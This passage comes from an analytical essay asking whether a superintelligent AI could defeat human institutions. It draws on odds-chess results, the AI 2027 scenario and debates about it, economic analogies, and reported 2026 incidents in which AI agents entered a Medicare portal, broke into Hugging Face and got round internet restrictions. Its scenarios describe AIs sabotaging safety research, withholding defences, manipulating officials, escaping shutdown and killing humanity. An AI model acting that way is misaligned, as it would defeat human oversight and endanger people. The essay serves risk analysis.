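The matches differ in speed and hardware, so the table shows only the broad trend. Liang was rated 2687, and according to *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*, nobody rated so highly had taken knight odds from an engine before. Grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who helps run the bots, thought Nakamura had done rather well. Kaufman reported at the time that other players in the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version, without a win. Nakamura also drew a match of very fast games at queen odds. He then took rook odds in blitz, with three minutes per player plus two seconds a move, and lost 9.5–4.5. Kaufman says in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that he had expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference.

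Humans do much better when they have time to think. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes an event in which strong players had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move, and could earn money for wins and draws. In 31 games at rook odds, Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Under the Elo formula, that 71% score corresponds to a 155-point lead over opponents who averaged 2166. Leela therefore performed at a rating of 2321, roughly that of a FIDE Master, while playing up to 12 games at once on a home computer. Everyone who beat it at rook odds played with at least 97% accuracy, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost with over 90%.

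In blitz, the same bot had performed at 2909 against players from the top 50. The longer time limit was worth nearly 600 points to the humans. By comparison, Leela Chess Zero puts the difference between knight odds and rook odds at about 200 points in slow games:

| Missing piece | Size of handicap (one pawn = 1) | Human who breaks even |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knight | 3 | Rated about 2600, slow games |
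| Rook | 4 | Rated about 2400, slow games |
| Queen | 8 | Close to International Master strength, blitz |

If a full-strength engine is rated about 3600, a player rated 2400 would normally score one point in a thousand games against it. When the engine starts without a rook, that rises to one point in two games. This comparison is rough, because engine ratings come mostly from games against other engines and Leela was not playing at full strength.

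The newest results, from March 2026, come from a challenge in which Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 games against a bot that gives up its queen in exchange for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports more than 400 games by masters and grandmasters at three minutes plus one second a move. Only Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is over 2700, succeeded, by 20 to 14. Beating the bot took more than 70 moves on average. This casts some doubt on Hoel's claim that complexity makes intelligence matter less, because every extra move gives the weaker player another chance to make a mistake.

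These figures come from the people who run the bots. Casual online games may also overstate Leela's strength, a possibility that *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* raises about its own statistics. This is less of a problem for the games in Jerusalem, where there was prize money.

Hoel's king and pawns are still hopeless, because the missing pieces are worth about 29 pawns on Kaufman's values, more than three queens. But the results should make people less confident about how large a handicap must be before a game is hopeless. Most masters would have expected to win easily with an extra rook, and many have now lost such a game. The amount of material that skill could replace also depended on how well the developers had prepared the engine for human mistakes and how long the humans had to think.

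### A champion against a crowd

Institutions combine many people, while the odds bots play one person at a time. Two games between a grandmaster and a crowd come closer to a contest with an institution. In June 1999 Kasparov began a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries, who had a day to vote on each move. The crowd resigned four months later, after 62 moves. Kasparov said he had never put as much effort into any other game. In 2025 Carlsen played about 143,000 people on Chess.com, also at a day per move. They used a form of chess that shuffles the starting position, so memorised openings were little help. The crowd forced a draw after 32 moves.

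If a typical voter was rated 1500, that voter alone would need about 2,850 games to score one point against Carlsen at his peak, but the crowd scored half a point in one game. It did so well because it did not average its members' opinions. In the 1999 game against Kasparov, the voters mostly followed Irina Krush, a 15-year-old master who analysed the game with others on a public forum, so the group played about as well as its best analysts. But Kasparov could read the forum, and when Krush's advice on one late move did not reach the voters in time, they chose a different move.

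Two games are weak evidence, and some voters surely consulted a chess engine. The crowd also gained less from its numbers than a country would, because the voters shared one set of pieces and made one move at a time, whereas 143,000 people outside a game can do many things at once. On the other hand, the crowd was more united than a country is likely to be, since all of the voters wanted Carlsen to lose.

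### What a chessboard leaves out

Unlike a real conflict, a chess game has fixed rules, two players and a known number of pieces, and the pieces never change sides. The lack of these constraints in a real conflict could help either side.

In shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own. An AI that can hire, persuade or blackmail people is playing something closer to shogi, because every official it wins over strengthens its side and weakens the other. This makes Hoel's single drone much less hopeless. But governments can also recruit, by using rival AI systems or offering the AI's human helpers immunity in return for evidence. Other countries could join either side, and two enemies might unite against an AI or compete for its help.

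Chess players can see all of each other's pieces and have to start when the clock does. An AI could hide its money and computing power and wait until it had enough. Secrecy can also put the AI at a disadvantage when it cannot tell how much its developers know, or whether an unguarded server is a trap.

In chess, taking turns protects the slower player. If White could make ten moves for each of Black's, the ratio Amodei gives for AI and human actions, White could win before Black moved, because checkmate takes only four moves when Black makes none. But many actions in the world take a fixed time, and a factory is not built ten times faster because its owner thinks faster. The slower side may also have options that chess does not allow, such as cutting off its opponent's electricity.

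Chess players cannot trade, because one player's gain is the other's loss. An AI with few resources, however, could do well by selling useful work. One of Hoel's readers thought the AI would settle for a safe niche, since staying alive is much easier than ruling the world. Another thought people would gradually hand over their decisions because the AI made better ones, until it controlled everything without a fight. Trade makes war less attractive in both cases, but in the second it is also how the AI gains control.

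Finally, chess players can play repeatedly. By December 2025 the odds bots had played more than a million games against humans. Nobody can practise taking over the world or preventing a takeover in this way, though both sides could use simulations of uncertain quality.

### Does the advantage shrink over longer plans?

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman think chess misleads people mainly because it is so predictable. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, they argue that better information processing helps less as plans get longer. Advanced weather models easily beat simple ones for the next few days, but lose that advantage further ahead because chaos limits prediction. They expect the same of strategy, and think an AI would be a far better engineer than a human but only slightly better, if at all, at running a company or a country for ten years.

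Barak and Edelman also change the players in the game. Humans would have AI tools for writing code, designing proteins or securing computers, and these tools can work without long-term goals. The relevant contest is therefore between people with such tools and an AI that makes its own long-term plans. Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, the other run entirely by AI. The AI firm would dominate only if its long-range planning were worth much more than a human's, which they doubt.

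Their evidence from human careers is weak. They cite scores from Swedish army entrance tests, in which doctors were about 1.2 standard deviations above average and chief executives of large companies about 0.85. They argue that leaders would come from the top 0.1% if raw cognitive skill were the key to leadership. But companies also choose leaders for experience, contacts and ambition, and we can learn little about a mind far outside the human range from differences among Swedish men. In the same data, chief executives' scores rise with the size of the company, from 0.4 at the smallest firms to 0.85 at the largest, whereas we would expect them to fall if intelligence mattered less in jobs that involve more people.

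One reader objected that an AI needs only one long plan that works, while Barak and Edelman would have to show that none does. This puts too much of the burden of proof on them, since they claim only that long plans would generally bring little advantage. But that general claim is little reassurance if the AI can choose the exceptions, such as plans with few steps and few people to predict.

When Barak and Edelman wrote, GPT-3 was a leading language model, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) had achieved little outside games. AI systems now complete much longer tasks, but they were writing about plans that last for years and involve many people. Such plans are far beyond anything METR can reliably measure.

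Chess offers some support for their idea that tools can close a gap. In 1998 Kasparov beat the grandmaster Veselin Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess. A month later they played a match in which each used a computer, and they drew 3–3. Kasparov was better at calculating tactics, but in the second match both players had a machine to do it.

Barak and Edelman note that teams of humans and engines used to beat engines playing alone in these "advanced chess" matches, but that no major tournament of this kind seems to have taken place since the engines' big jump in strength, presumably because the humans had nothing left to add. A human chief executive could still have something to add if long-range decisions really are as unpredictable as Barak and Edelman believe, and if the firm's AI engineers keep working for the firm.

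## Scenarios in which institutions do not respond

A **static assumption** is the assumption, often unstated, that one side of a contest stays the same while the other changes. In stories about a superintelligence, the unchanging side is usually the human one. These stories describe every stage of the AI's improvement but give little detail about anyone else, so readers imagine governments as they know them today. But governments can pass emergency laws, buy equipment, find allies and copy what the other side has invented, so the outcome of a contest that lasts months or years depends on how much they change during it.

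### The "race" ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* has drawn this criticism most directly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published the scenario with Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland and others in April 2025. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for superhuman AI, though their median forecast was later. The scenario follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, month by month and has two endings, a "slowdown" in which people keep control and a "race" in which they lose it.

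Early in 2027, China steals an OpenBrain model, and the White House adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. By September, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4. Each copy is better at AI research than any human and thinks about 50 times as fast, so OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-4 also has goals of its own, and it sabotages the research that might expose them. Weaker AI monitors catch it, but the evidence is circumstantial.

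Institutions then react strongly. A whistleblower leaks a memo to the New York Times, Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company managers and government officials. Safety researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using it, because the evidence against it is inconclusive and the leading Chinese developer, DeepCent, is only two months behind.

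After the vote, the institutions do little except what the AI suggests. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to senior officials through ordinary lobbying and very good advice. AI 2027 claims the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. December 2027 is probably the last month when people could have kept control. In 2028, Agent-5 persuades American generals to take humans out of weapons decisions, and the Chinese AIs make the same case in Beijing. A year later, the two sides' AIs design a joint successor, Consensus-1, which both governments welcome as the guarantor of a peace treaty. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with an engineered disease.

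Some people in this story do respond. They notice the danger in time, and two changed votes would have stopped Agent-4. If the story contains an assumption that people don't respond, it comes in after the vote and applies to everyone outside OpenBrain and DeepCent.

### Buterin's objection

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, accepts the scenario's timeline for the sake of argument, although he expects superhuman AI later than 2027. He complains that the leading AI gains "godlike" powers while everyone else's economy and defences stay roughly where they were. He finds this inconsistent with the scenario's own details, which include cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, the second strongest can fit our buildings with sensors, lamps and air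 filters.

He works through the example of disease. Epidemiologists measure how contagious a disease is by R0, the average number of people one patient infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak shrinks once that number falls below 1. Buterin's rough guesses are that cleaner indoor air could cut transmission 4 times, that telling people within hours that they are infected could cut it 3 times, and that a modest boost to the immune system could cut it 1.5 times. The effects multiply:

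4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

Measles is one of the most contagious diseases known, with an R0 usually put at 12 to 18. Dividing that by 18 gives 0.67 to 1, which is enough to stop measles, though with no margin at the top of the range.

That calculation assumes that everyone adopts every measure. If each measure reaches only 80% of the transmission it could affect, cleaner air leaves 0.2 + 0.8/4 = 0.4 of the original transmission, cutting it by a factor of 2.5 instead of 4. Testing cuts transmission by a factor of about 2.1 and the immune boost by about 1.4, for a combined factor of only 7.3. A measles patient who would have infected 15 people then infects two, so the disease still spreads. Even after the measures are invented, landlords, employers and health departments have to put them in place nearly everywhere to stop it.

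Buterin argues that if an attack were likely to fail even in part, this might deter an AI that already holds a comfortable position and has a lot to lose. He does not predict a clean win for humanity. He also names three conditions: local authorities that are not all controlled by Consensus-1 must run physical security, Consensus-1 must be unable to disable everyone's computer systems at once, and it must not control public information so completely that nobody bothers with defence.

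He is more hopeful than most people about the last two. Software developers could use AI to find flaws in their own code before they release it. If 100 million superintelligent copies cannot produce secure code for the systems that keep us alive, he says, we should doubt that superintelligence is as powerful as imagined. He wants people to have their own AI advisers to protect them against manipulation, so that a superhuman persuader faces a human helped by an AI that is only slightly less capable than the persuader.

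As with code, an author who gives the attacker any other tool should either give the defenders the same generation of that tool or explain why they do not have it.

### Who would build the defences?

Kokotajlo (2025) offers an explanation in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a forum post in which he reposted Buterin's essay and answered it point by point. In his account, OpenBrain and DeepCent spend 2028 absorbing, partnering with or crushing their competitors. The wonderful technologies of 2029 therefore come almost entirely from their AIs, which all work towards goals that people do not share. Nobody in the race ending learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so the loyal advisers Buterin wants do not exist. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, similarly replied that if a defence stood in the way of a takeover, the AIs could fail to produce it or produce a poor version.

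This removes the contradiction, because the defences improve but the wrong parties control them. However, the verdict then depends on a wave of mergers that, as Kokotajlo recalls, the published race ending never mentions.

Tom Davidson doubted that the AIs could hold back so much without being detected. A worried company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and ask human experts for 50 of their own. If the experts listed an excellent idea that the AI had left out, that would be evidence that the AI was holding back, and the company could retrain it.

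Kokotajlo replied by comparing the AI to OpenAI. Outside experts, he argued, could easily list the reforms that would best stop OpenAI from accumulating too much power. OpenAI is probably not carrying out the top ten, yet hardly anyone treats this as proof of bad intentions. An AI could likewise run impressive defensive projects and neglect only the ones that would stop it. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, thought the analogy worked only if just a few employees were suspicious, because a whole company that distrusted its AI would have the kind of leverage over it that the US government and civil society together have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo agreed and said he had been imagining leaders who trusted Agent-5.

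They also disagreed about how much of a head start matters. Kokotajlo feared that friendly AIs six months behind the leader would lose. He would be more optimistic if several American companies were within three months of the front, but he expects that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back more than three months. Davidson thought a six-month delay was fine, because rolling out physical infrastructure on a large scale takes years. Each is right about a different part of the contest. In six months, Agent-4 would make 26 years of progress in algorithms, while a builder putting filters into a million schools and offices would complete one stage of the job.

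The dates in the story make this harder for the defenders. People could probably still switch Agent-5 off until December 2027, about two months after the committee's vote. Defences finished by then would not depend on Agent-5, but two months is hardly enough to build any. The attack comes two and a half years later, but Agent-5 and its allies do most of the building during that time. Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own version of the story, and predicted that Buterin would get stuck on who builds the advisers and when.

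Even a world with many AIs might not be safe. Demski pointed out that hundreds of companies would still train their AIs by similar methods on similar data, so the AIs might share the same faults. Finnveden thought that several misaligned AIs would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Davidson asked why they would side with each other when any one of them could inform on the rest. He argued that courts and contracts make human promises believable, while an AI that is planning a coup has shown its partners that its promises are unreliable. Finnveden answered that he thought humanity was less than 50% likely to make a generous offer to the AIs, even if such an offer would save it.

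| | Kokotajlo and Demski | Buterin and Davidson |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIs near the front | Two power centres, after mergers | Several, if policy prevents centralisation |
| A six-month gap | Probably decisive | Short compared with years of construction |
| Trust | Perhaps no AI is loyal to people, and all share similar faults | One may be loyal, or may gain by informing on the others |
| Withheld defences | Too ambiguous to prove anything | A warning sign that experts could test for |

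Most of this has little to do with how clever the AI is. For instance, competition regulators would decide whether OpenBrain may buy its rivals.

Kokotajlo conceded that he expects real events to be messier than his story, perhaps more like a war than a single clean strike. He still thinks humanity would be in a grim position, because an AI that the government trusted would have both more skill and more resources than its opponents. For example, secure power grids would not save France if it had to fight an army of robots built by the world's two largest economies. The AI would no longer have the handicap described in the last section.

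The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organisation, later changed the number of rivals in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), which gives OpenBrain two American competitors only a month behind. The competition pushes all three companies to sell powerful models early, and one of these models contributes to four deaths in a hospital. Congress responds with a law that gives the Department of Energy access to the companies' models for testing and provides $1.5 billion for safety research. When the memo about Agent-4 leaks, the president orders a rival company's AI to examine Agent-4, then has Agent-4 shut down. Copies of Agent-4 escape and find hosts in over a dozen countries. But they and a Chinese ally put their chance of a takeover at only 10%, so they settle for three-quarters of outer space, while humanity keeps the Earth and the remaining quarter.

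The outcome therefore changes from extinction to a settlement that requires large concessions. We can't attribute all of this change to the extra rivals, because the author also made alignment slightly easier, the government somewhat more competent, and Agent-4 unwilling to accept a shutdown. One reader thought even this government was too competent. He cited polls in which voters rank AI among the least important issues, and expected people to forget four hospital deaths within days. He thought it would take something like 10,000 deaths to change policy.

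### The same mistake in economics

Economists have a name for a closely related error. By the 1960s, they had noticed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, and some concluded that a government could buy lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. Robert Lucas objected in a 1976 paper, *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, that such patterns depend on what people expect, and that a new policy changes what they expect. A simple version is

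u = u* − a(π − πᵉ)

where u is unemployment, u* is its normal rate, π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, and a is a positive number. Suppose the normal rate is 5%, a is 0.5 and people expect 2% inflation. In a year when inflation turns out to be 4%, unemployment falls to 4%. A government that finds this in the records might decide to hold inflation at 4% permanently. Workers and firms then come to expect 4%, the bracket becomes zero, and unemployment returns to 5%. The country has twice the inflation and no extra jobs.

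The old figures were accurate, but they described people living under the old policy. Similarly, the several years that Congress usually takes to act, which Amodei mentions, describe a Congress facing ordinary problems. The Lucas critique is a reason to distrust that figure in a contest with a superintelligence. The true figure is not necessarily lower, since a frightened legislature might also panic or split. Economists often make the opposite mistake, using models in which everyone foresees the future and adapts to it perfectly.

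### Sleepwalk bias

Stefan Schubert described the same tendency in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), where he argued that people who predict disasters too often expect others to sleepwalk into them. His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to head off a bloody revolution, environmentalists' predictions that resources would run out, and the expectation that computers would fail at the start of 2000. Schubert thinks most or all of these could have ended in catastrophe if people had not worked hard to prevent it.

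One cause he gives is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it. Another is that people confuse predicting a disaster with warning of what will happen if nobody acts. The social theorist Jon Elster described a related "younger sibling syndrome", in which we know that we ourselves plan and worry but do not easily imagine other people doing so.

Readers of the essay offered counterexamples. Diplomats had more than a month to resolve the crisis that led to the First World War but failed to find a way out. Fishing fleets emptied major fisheries after people had seen the danger, and climate change continues despite decades of warnings. One reader cited the Cold War as a disaster that humanity saw coming and avoided, but another replied that the Soviet Union had simply fallen apart, to everyone's surprise, after several close calls. These examples are only the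 ones that came to mind. One reader suggested checking a representative sample of past warnings to see how often people acted in time, which would be the right test but is hard to carry out. Schubert claims only that the bias is one reason to think we are too pessimistic, and that other reasons might outweigh it.

The most useful part of his essay may be a list he added later of the conditions in which people do sleepwalk into disaster. They may fail to respond when the disaster arrives too fast, when nobody can be sure it is coming, when voters have more pressing concerns, when the parties involved are in conflict or leave the work to each other, or when the problem turns out to be technically harder than it looked.

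*AI 2027* meets most of these conditions. Progress is extremely fast, the evidence against Agent-4 is inconclusive, the US government fears China, and OpenBrain underestimates how hard alignment is. The exception is that the public is paying attention, with 20% of Americans naming AI as the country's most important problem. The scenario's institutions fail for reasons that have made real ones fail, which is a fair defence of it. But the story gives us little reason to expect the same failure if one of the conditions did not hold, for example if progress took ten years instead of one.

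Early in the covid pandemic, an economist friend of Schubert's used the idea to forecast fairly few deaths in most rich countries, but only because their governments would take drastic measures. Governments did take such measures within weeks, on a scale few people had thought possible, but many rich countries still lost a great many people. Yudkowsky drew a gloomier lesson from covid in a comment he left under Kokotajlo's repost before reading Buterin's essay. He wrote that even after the pandemic, governments had not stopped risky research on viruses, let alone invested heavily in defences against the next pandemic. He also asked why, before chatbots began causing delusions, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of them. So governments may respond strongly during a disaster and still do little about the next one.

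### Forecasts that defeat themselves

If people act on a forecast, they can make it false. Suppose a disaster has a 60% chance of happening if everyone ignores it, and that a published forecast of probability q reduces the risk in proportion to the alarm it causes. The real probability is then

0.6 × (1 − q)

If a risk would be 60% without a forecast, and publishing a forecast of p lowers it to 0.6 × (1 − p), a forecaster who publishes 60% brings the risk down to 24% and looks like an alarmist. A forecaster who foresees this and publishes 24% causes less alarm, and the risk is about 46%. Only a published forecast of 37.5% matches the resulting risk, because 0.6 × (1 − 0.375) = 0.375. In practice, nobody knows how strongly people will react, so nobody can calculate the right number this way.

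If a predicted disaster doesn't happen, that is only weak evidence that the forecaster was wrong, because people may have heeded the warning and prevented it. People have since scored the dated predictions in *AI 2027*, but the scores don't show whether a prediction failed because it was mistaken or because somebody acted on it.

According to Schubert, people may publish unconditional predictions because these are more effective than conditional warnings. Readers can easily dismiss "There will be a disaster if nobody acts" because they know that somebody will act. But an unconditional prediction leaves readers to guess how much of a response the forecaster assumed. Kokotajlo and colleagues called their scenario their best guess about the effects of superhuman AI, but stressed that they endorsed neither ending as a plan. It would help if forecasters gave two probabilities, one with the response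 they expect and one without it.

Optimistic forecasts can defeat themselves too. If everyone is confident that institutions will respond, fewer people will press them to do it.

### What institutions did in 2026

Several AI systems did things in 2026 that their developers had not authorised, so institutions had real incidents to respond to. In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the access to 18 June, though it was early on 19 June in Australian time. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, about 12 weeks later.

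Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the government's side from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. With dates from other reports, the sequence is:

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 June | Agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers this | 54 |
| 1 September | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, meets the deputy prime minister | 75 |
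| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 84 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 85 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 93 |
| 10 November | The government accepts all 18 recommendations of a rapid review | 145 |

OpenAI took 54 days to notice the breach and another 30 to report it, so more than half of the 145 days had passed before anyone in the government could have known. HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*, which relays reporting by The Guardian, mentions the meeting on 1 September and adds that OpenAI staff used AI to draft parts of the email, although people checked and sent it. The email went to an inbox for public tips that staff check once a day. The politicians, who are usually the slow party in these thought experiments, took 52 days from learning of the breach to accept the results of the review.

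It is less clear what the government accepted. Albanese told reporters that companies would have to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents (CNA, *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*, 2026). The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) describes plans for a new regulator and independent checks of the most advanced models. But according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the review recommends only that officials consider time limits for reporting, and it creates no new duty and sets no start date. Ministers had hoped to present bills by the end of 2026 and pass them early in 2027.

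OpenAI changed its practice sooner. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company's response had not been good enough. He said OpenAI now watched models in real time during tests, which had allowed it to tell the state of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. This is the company's own account, but cutting the delay from a month to two days is a large change.

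In a more serious incident in July, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI realised on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks. After an agent got round internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI said it would pause all other training and tool use by its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI also shelved a model planned for October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September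 2026).

These pauses are close to what the safety researchers in *AI 2027* asked the Oversight Committee for and did not get. People who write about AI races often assume no company will pause while its competitors carry on, but OpenAI chose to. OpenAI also decides when to start again, and the September incident came about three weeks after it restarted its largest planned training run.

In late September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as voluntary in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026), and no court can enforce it. The next day, an official of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed an investigation of the leading AI developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens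 probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (September 2026). States have gone further, and New York's law on advanced AI takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

The investigations, the pauses and Australia's plans are evidence that institutions respond, and they came after incidents with no reported deaths. The reader who thought it would take 10,000 deaths was too pessimistic, at least about whether governments would promise to act. The main evidence that institutions respond too late is how long it took anyone to find out. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach only by searching old records, and the government depended on OpenAI to report it. There is also evidence that institutions respond too weakly: the American accord is voluntary, OpenAI sets the length of its own pauses, and Australia had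 not passed its new rules by the start of December.

Agent-4 would have done nearly 21 years of AI research in the 145 days between the breach and Australia's decision. But that comparison makes the static assumption again, because it sets the Australian government of 2026 against the AI of a fictional 2027. Officials who had been through several such incidents, and who had same-day alarms and a regulator already in place, would presumably be faster. The comparison also understates the institutions' difficulty in one respect, because Agent-5 is a trusted adviser to the officials who have to decide what to do about it, and none of the agents in these incidents had that role.

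## Scenarios in which institutions cannot be moved

The assumption that institutions stay fixed can also favour the humans. In some scenarios, a superintelligence invents a drug in an afternoon and then waits ten years for the trials, the permit and the vote. People mostly use these scenarios to forecast economic growth. The conclusion may not apply to a hostile superintelligence, because institutions that can delay an inventor who needs their approval may do little to stop an attacker who doesn't seek it.

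### Clean water for a poor city

In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama recalls a talk in which an engineer at a leading AI firm suggested that AGI would soon be able to provide clean drinking water to struggling cities in the developing world. Fukuyama replies that everyone already knows what a good water system looks like, but residents do not want to pay more for water, unionised workers do not want to lose their jobs to automation, and business owners do not want anyone digging up their streets. The finance minister has other priorities and cannot raise taxes. In many poor countries, armed gangs buy water where it is cheap and resell it at extortionate prices. Fukuyama thinks a superintelligent machine might understand these problems but would have "no way of overcoming them."

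Fukuyama makes the same argument about economic growth in general. Some people expect superintelligent AI to make advanced economies grow by 10 to 20% a year, compared with the 2 to 3% that now counts as substantial. Fukuyama doubts this because growth depends on making physical things, and designers have to build them, watch them fail and try again. He thinks people misjudge this because most of the new technology of the past two decades was software, which companies can copy almost without limit.

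His list of obstacles is convincing, but he stipulates that the machine can do nothing about them. He gives it a plan for the pipes but no money. An AI that earned money, or worked for a rich donor, could offer the workers pensions and lend the city what the minister cannot raise in taxes. This might still fail, since lenders and donors have been trying for decades. The example shows that a good plan is not enough, but it leaves open whether anything else would be.

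The gangs in his example also get what they want without a permit, and a hostile AI would be more like them than like the engineer.

### Why new technology spreads slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more detailed case for delay in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect large effects, but over decades. Researchers first invent a method, then companies build products with it, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adjust. Each stage has its own speed limit. They say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because the later stages would still take as long.

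One of their examples is the health software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly predicting sepsis from the treatment. Hospitals have good reason to adopt such tools slowly. Learning by trial and error also takes longer outside a computer. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars have needed more than two decades of a similar process because developers had to keep each round of testing safe.

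Even people who adopt a tool quickly may not use it much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours involved it. Electricity followed the same pattern more slowly. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, the gains hardly appeared in productivity statistics. Factory owners benefited only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained them.

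AI researchers seem to expect a long delay too. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median date for full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to deploy the machines, was 2116. Rewording such questions can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years, far less than the 69-year gap. But the later date was 48 years earlier than in the previous survey, which suggests that respondents did not hold a firm view about it.

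*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The history of electricity is a weak guide here because dynamos could not help redesign factories. Narayanan and Kapoor gave part of their answer in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in September 2025. They wrote that many of the limits on AI systems "are (and should be) external to those systems," so an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. With "and should be," they are recommending such limits as well as predicting them. A legislature can repeal limits such as safety rules, though not biological ones such as the time a cell takes to divide.

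Kapoor and Narayanan also write in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that slow adoption does not protect anyone from attack, because an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. Their case for safety from attack depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, and on how well society can withstand and recover from harm. Someone who cites the 40 years of electrification to show that a superintelligence could not take over is therefore using their argument about adoption when their argument about attack is the relevant one.

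### Hayek's planner

Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) describes an older contest between a mind and an institution, in which a central board that plans a whole economy is compared with the market. Hayek, an economist, argued that the board would lack the data it needed, because much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place. A foreman knows which machine is about to fail, and a shipper knows which boat will leave half empty. The board would see only statistics, which lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may be the ones that matter. Hayek did not question the board's ability to calculate. Economists had already worked out mathematically what the best use of resources would look like.

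Hayek concluded that people on the spot should make the decisions. They also need to know something about the rest of the economy, and prices give them this information in a very compressed form. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers use less of it, though few of them know the mine closed.

An obvious reply is that an AI could collect the information the board lacked. Planners in 1945 received paper reports, whereas an AI could follow invoices, sensors and messages from every firm as they appeared, without needing to average them. It could also work alongside the foreman. Sarma and colleagues review several arguments about deployment, including the possibility that advanced systems will learn on the job and remove the obstacles to their own use.

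Narayanan and Kapoor argue that much of the knowledge in an organisation is tacit. Its members have never written it down, so an AI cannot learn it passively from records. An AI might have to learn separately in each industry, or even in each company, and many companies will not want to share their data. People may also lie. A factory manager, for example, has a reason to understate what the factory can make if he or she expects a planner to base next year's target on this year's figures. Some of the facts do not exist yet, because customers may not know what they would pay for something until they have to choose.

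This answer is strong against a single mind in a single office but weaker against Amodei's country of geniuses, whose millions of copies can act independently. A copy in every workplace could be Hayek's person on the spot, and the copies could trade with one another at market prices, in which case the AI would succeed by reproducing the market.

Hayek was also writing about how to run an economy, which is a different task from seizing one, because a conqueror can leave the markets open and tax them.

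### The limits on Amodei's geniuses

An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. Amodei uses this example in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), his essay on the benefits of AI, to suggest that people should think about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a task gains from a bit more of it. He rejects the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world within days, and also the idea that it would add very little. He lists five things that limit it and suggests how some of the limits might soften with time:

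| Limit | Example | How it might soften |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed of the outside world | Animals and cells develop at their own pace | Experiments on cells replace some of those on animals |
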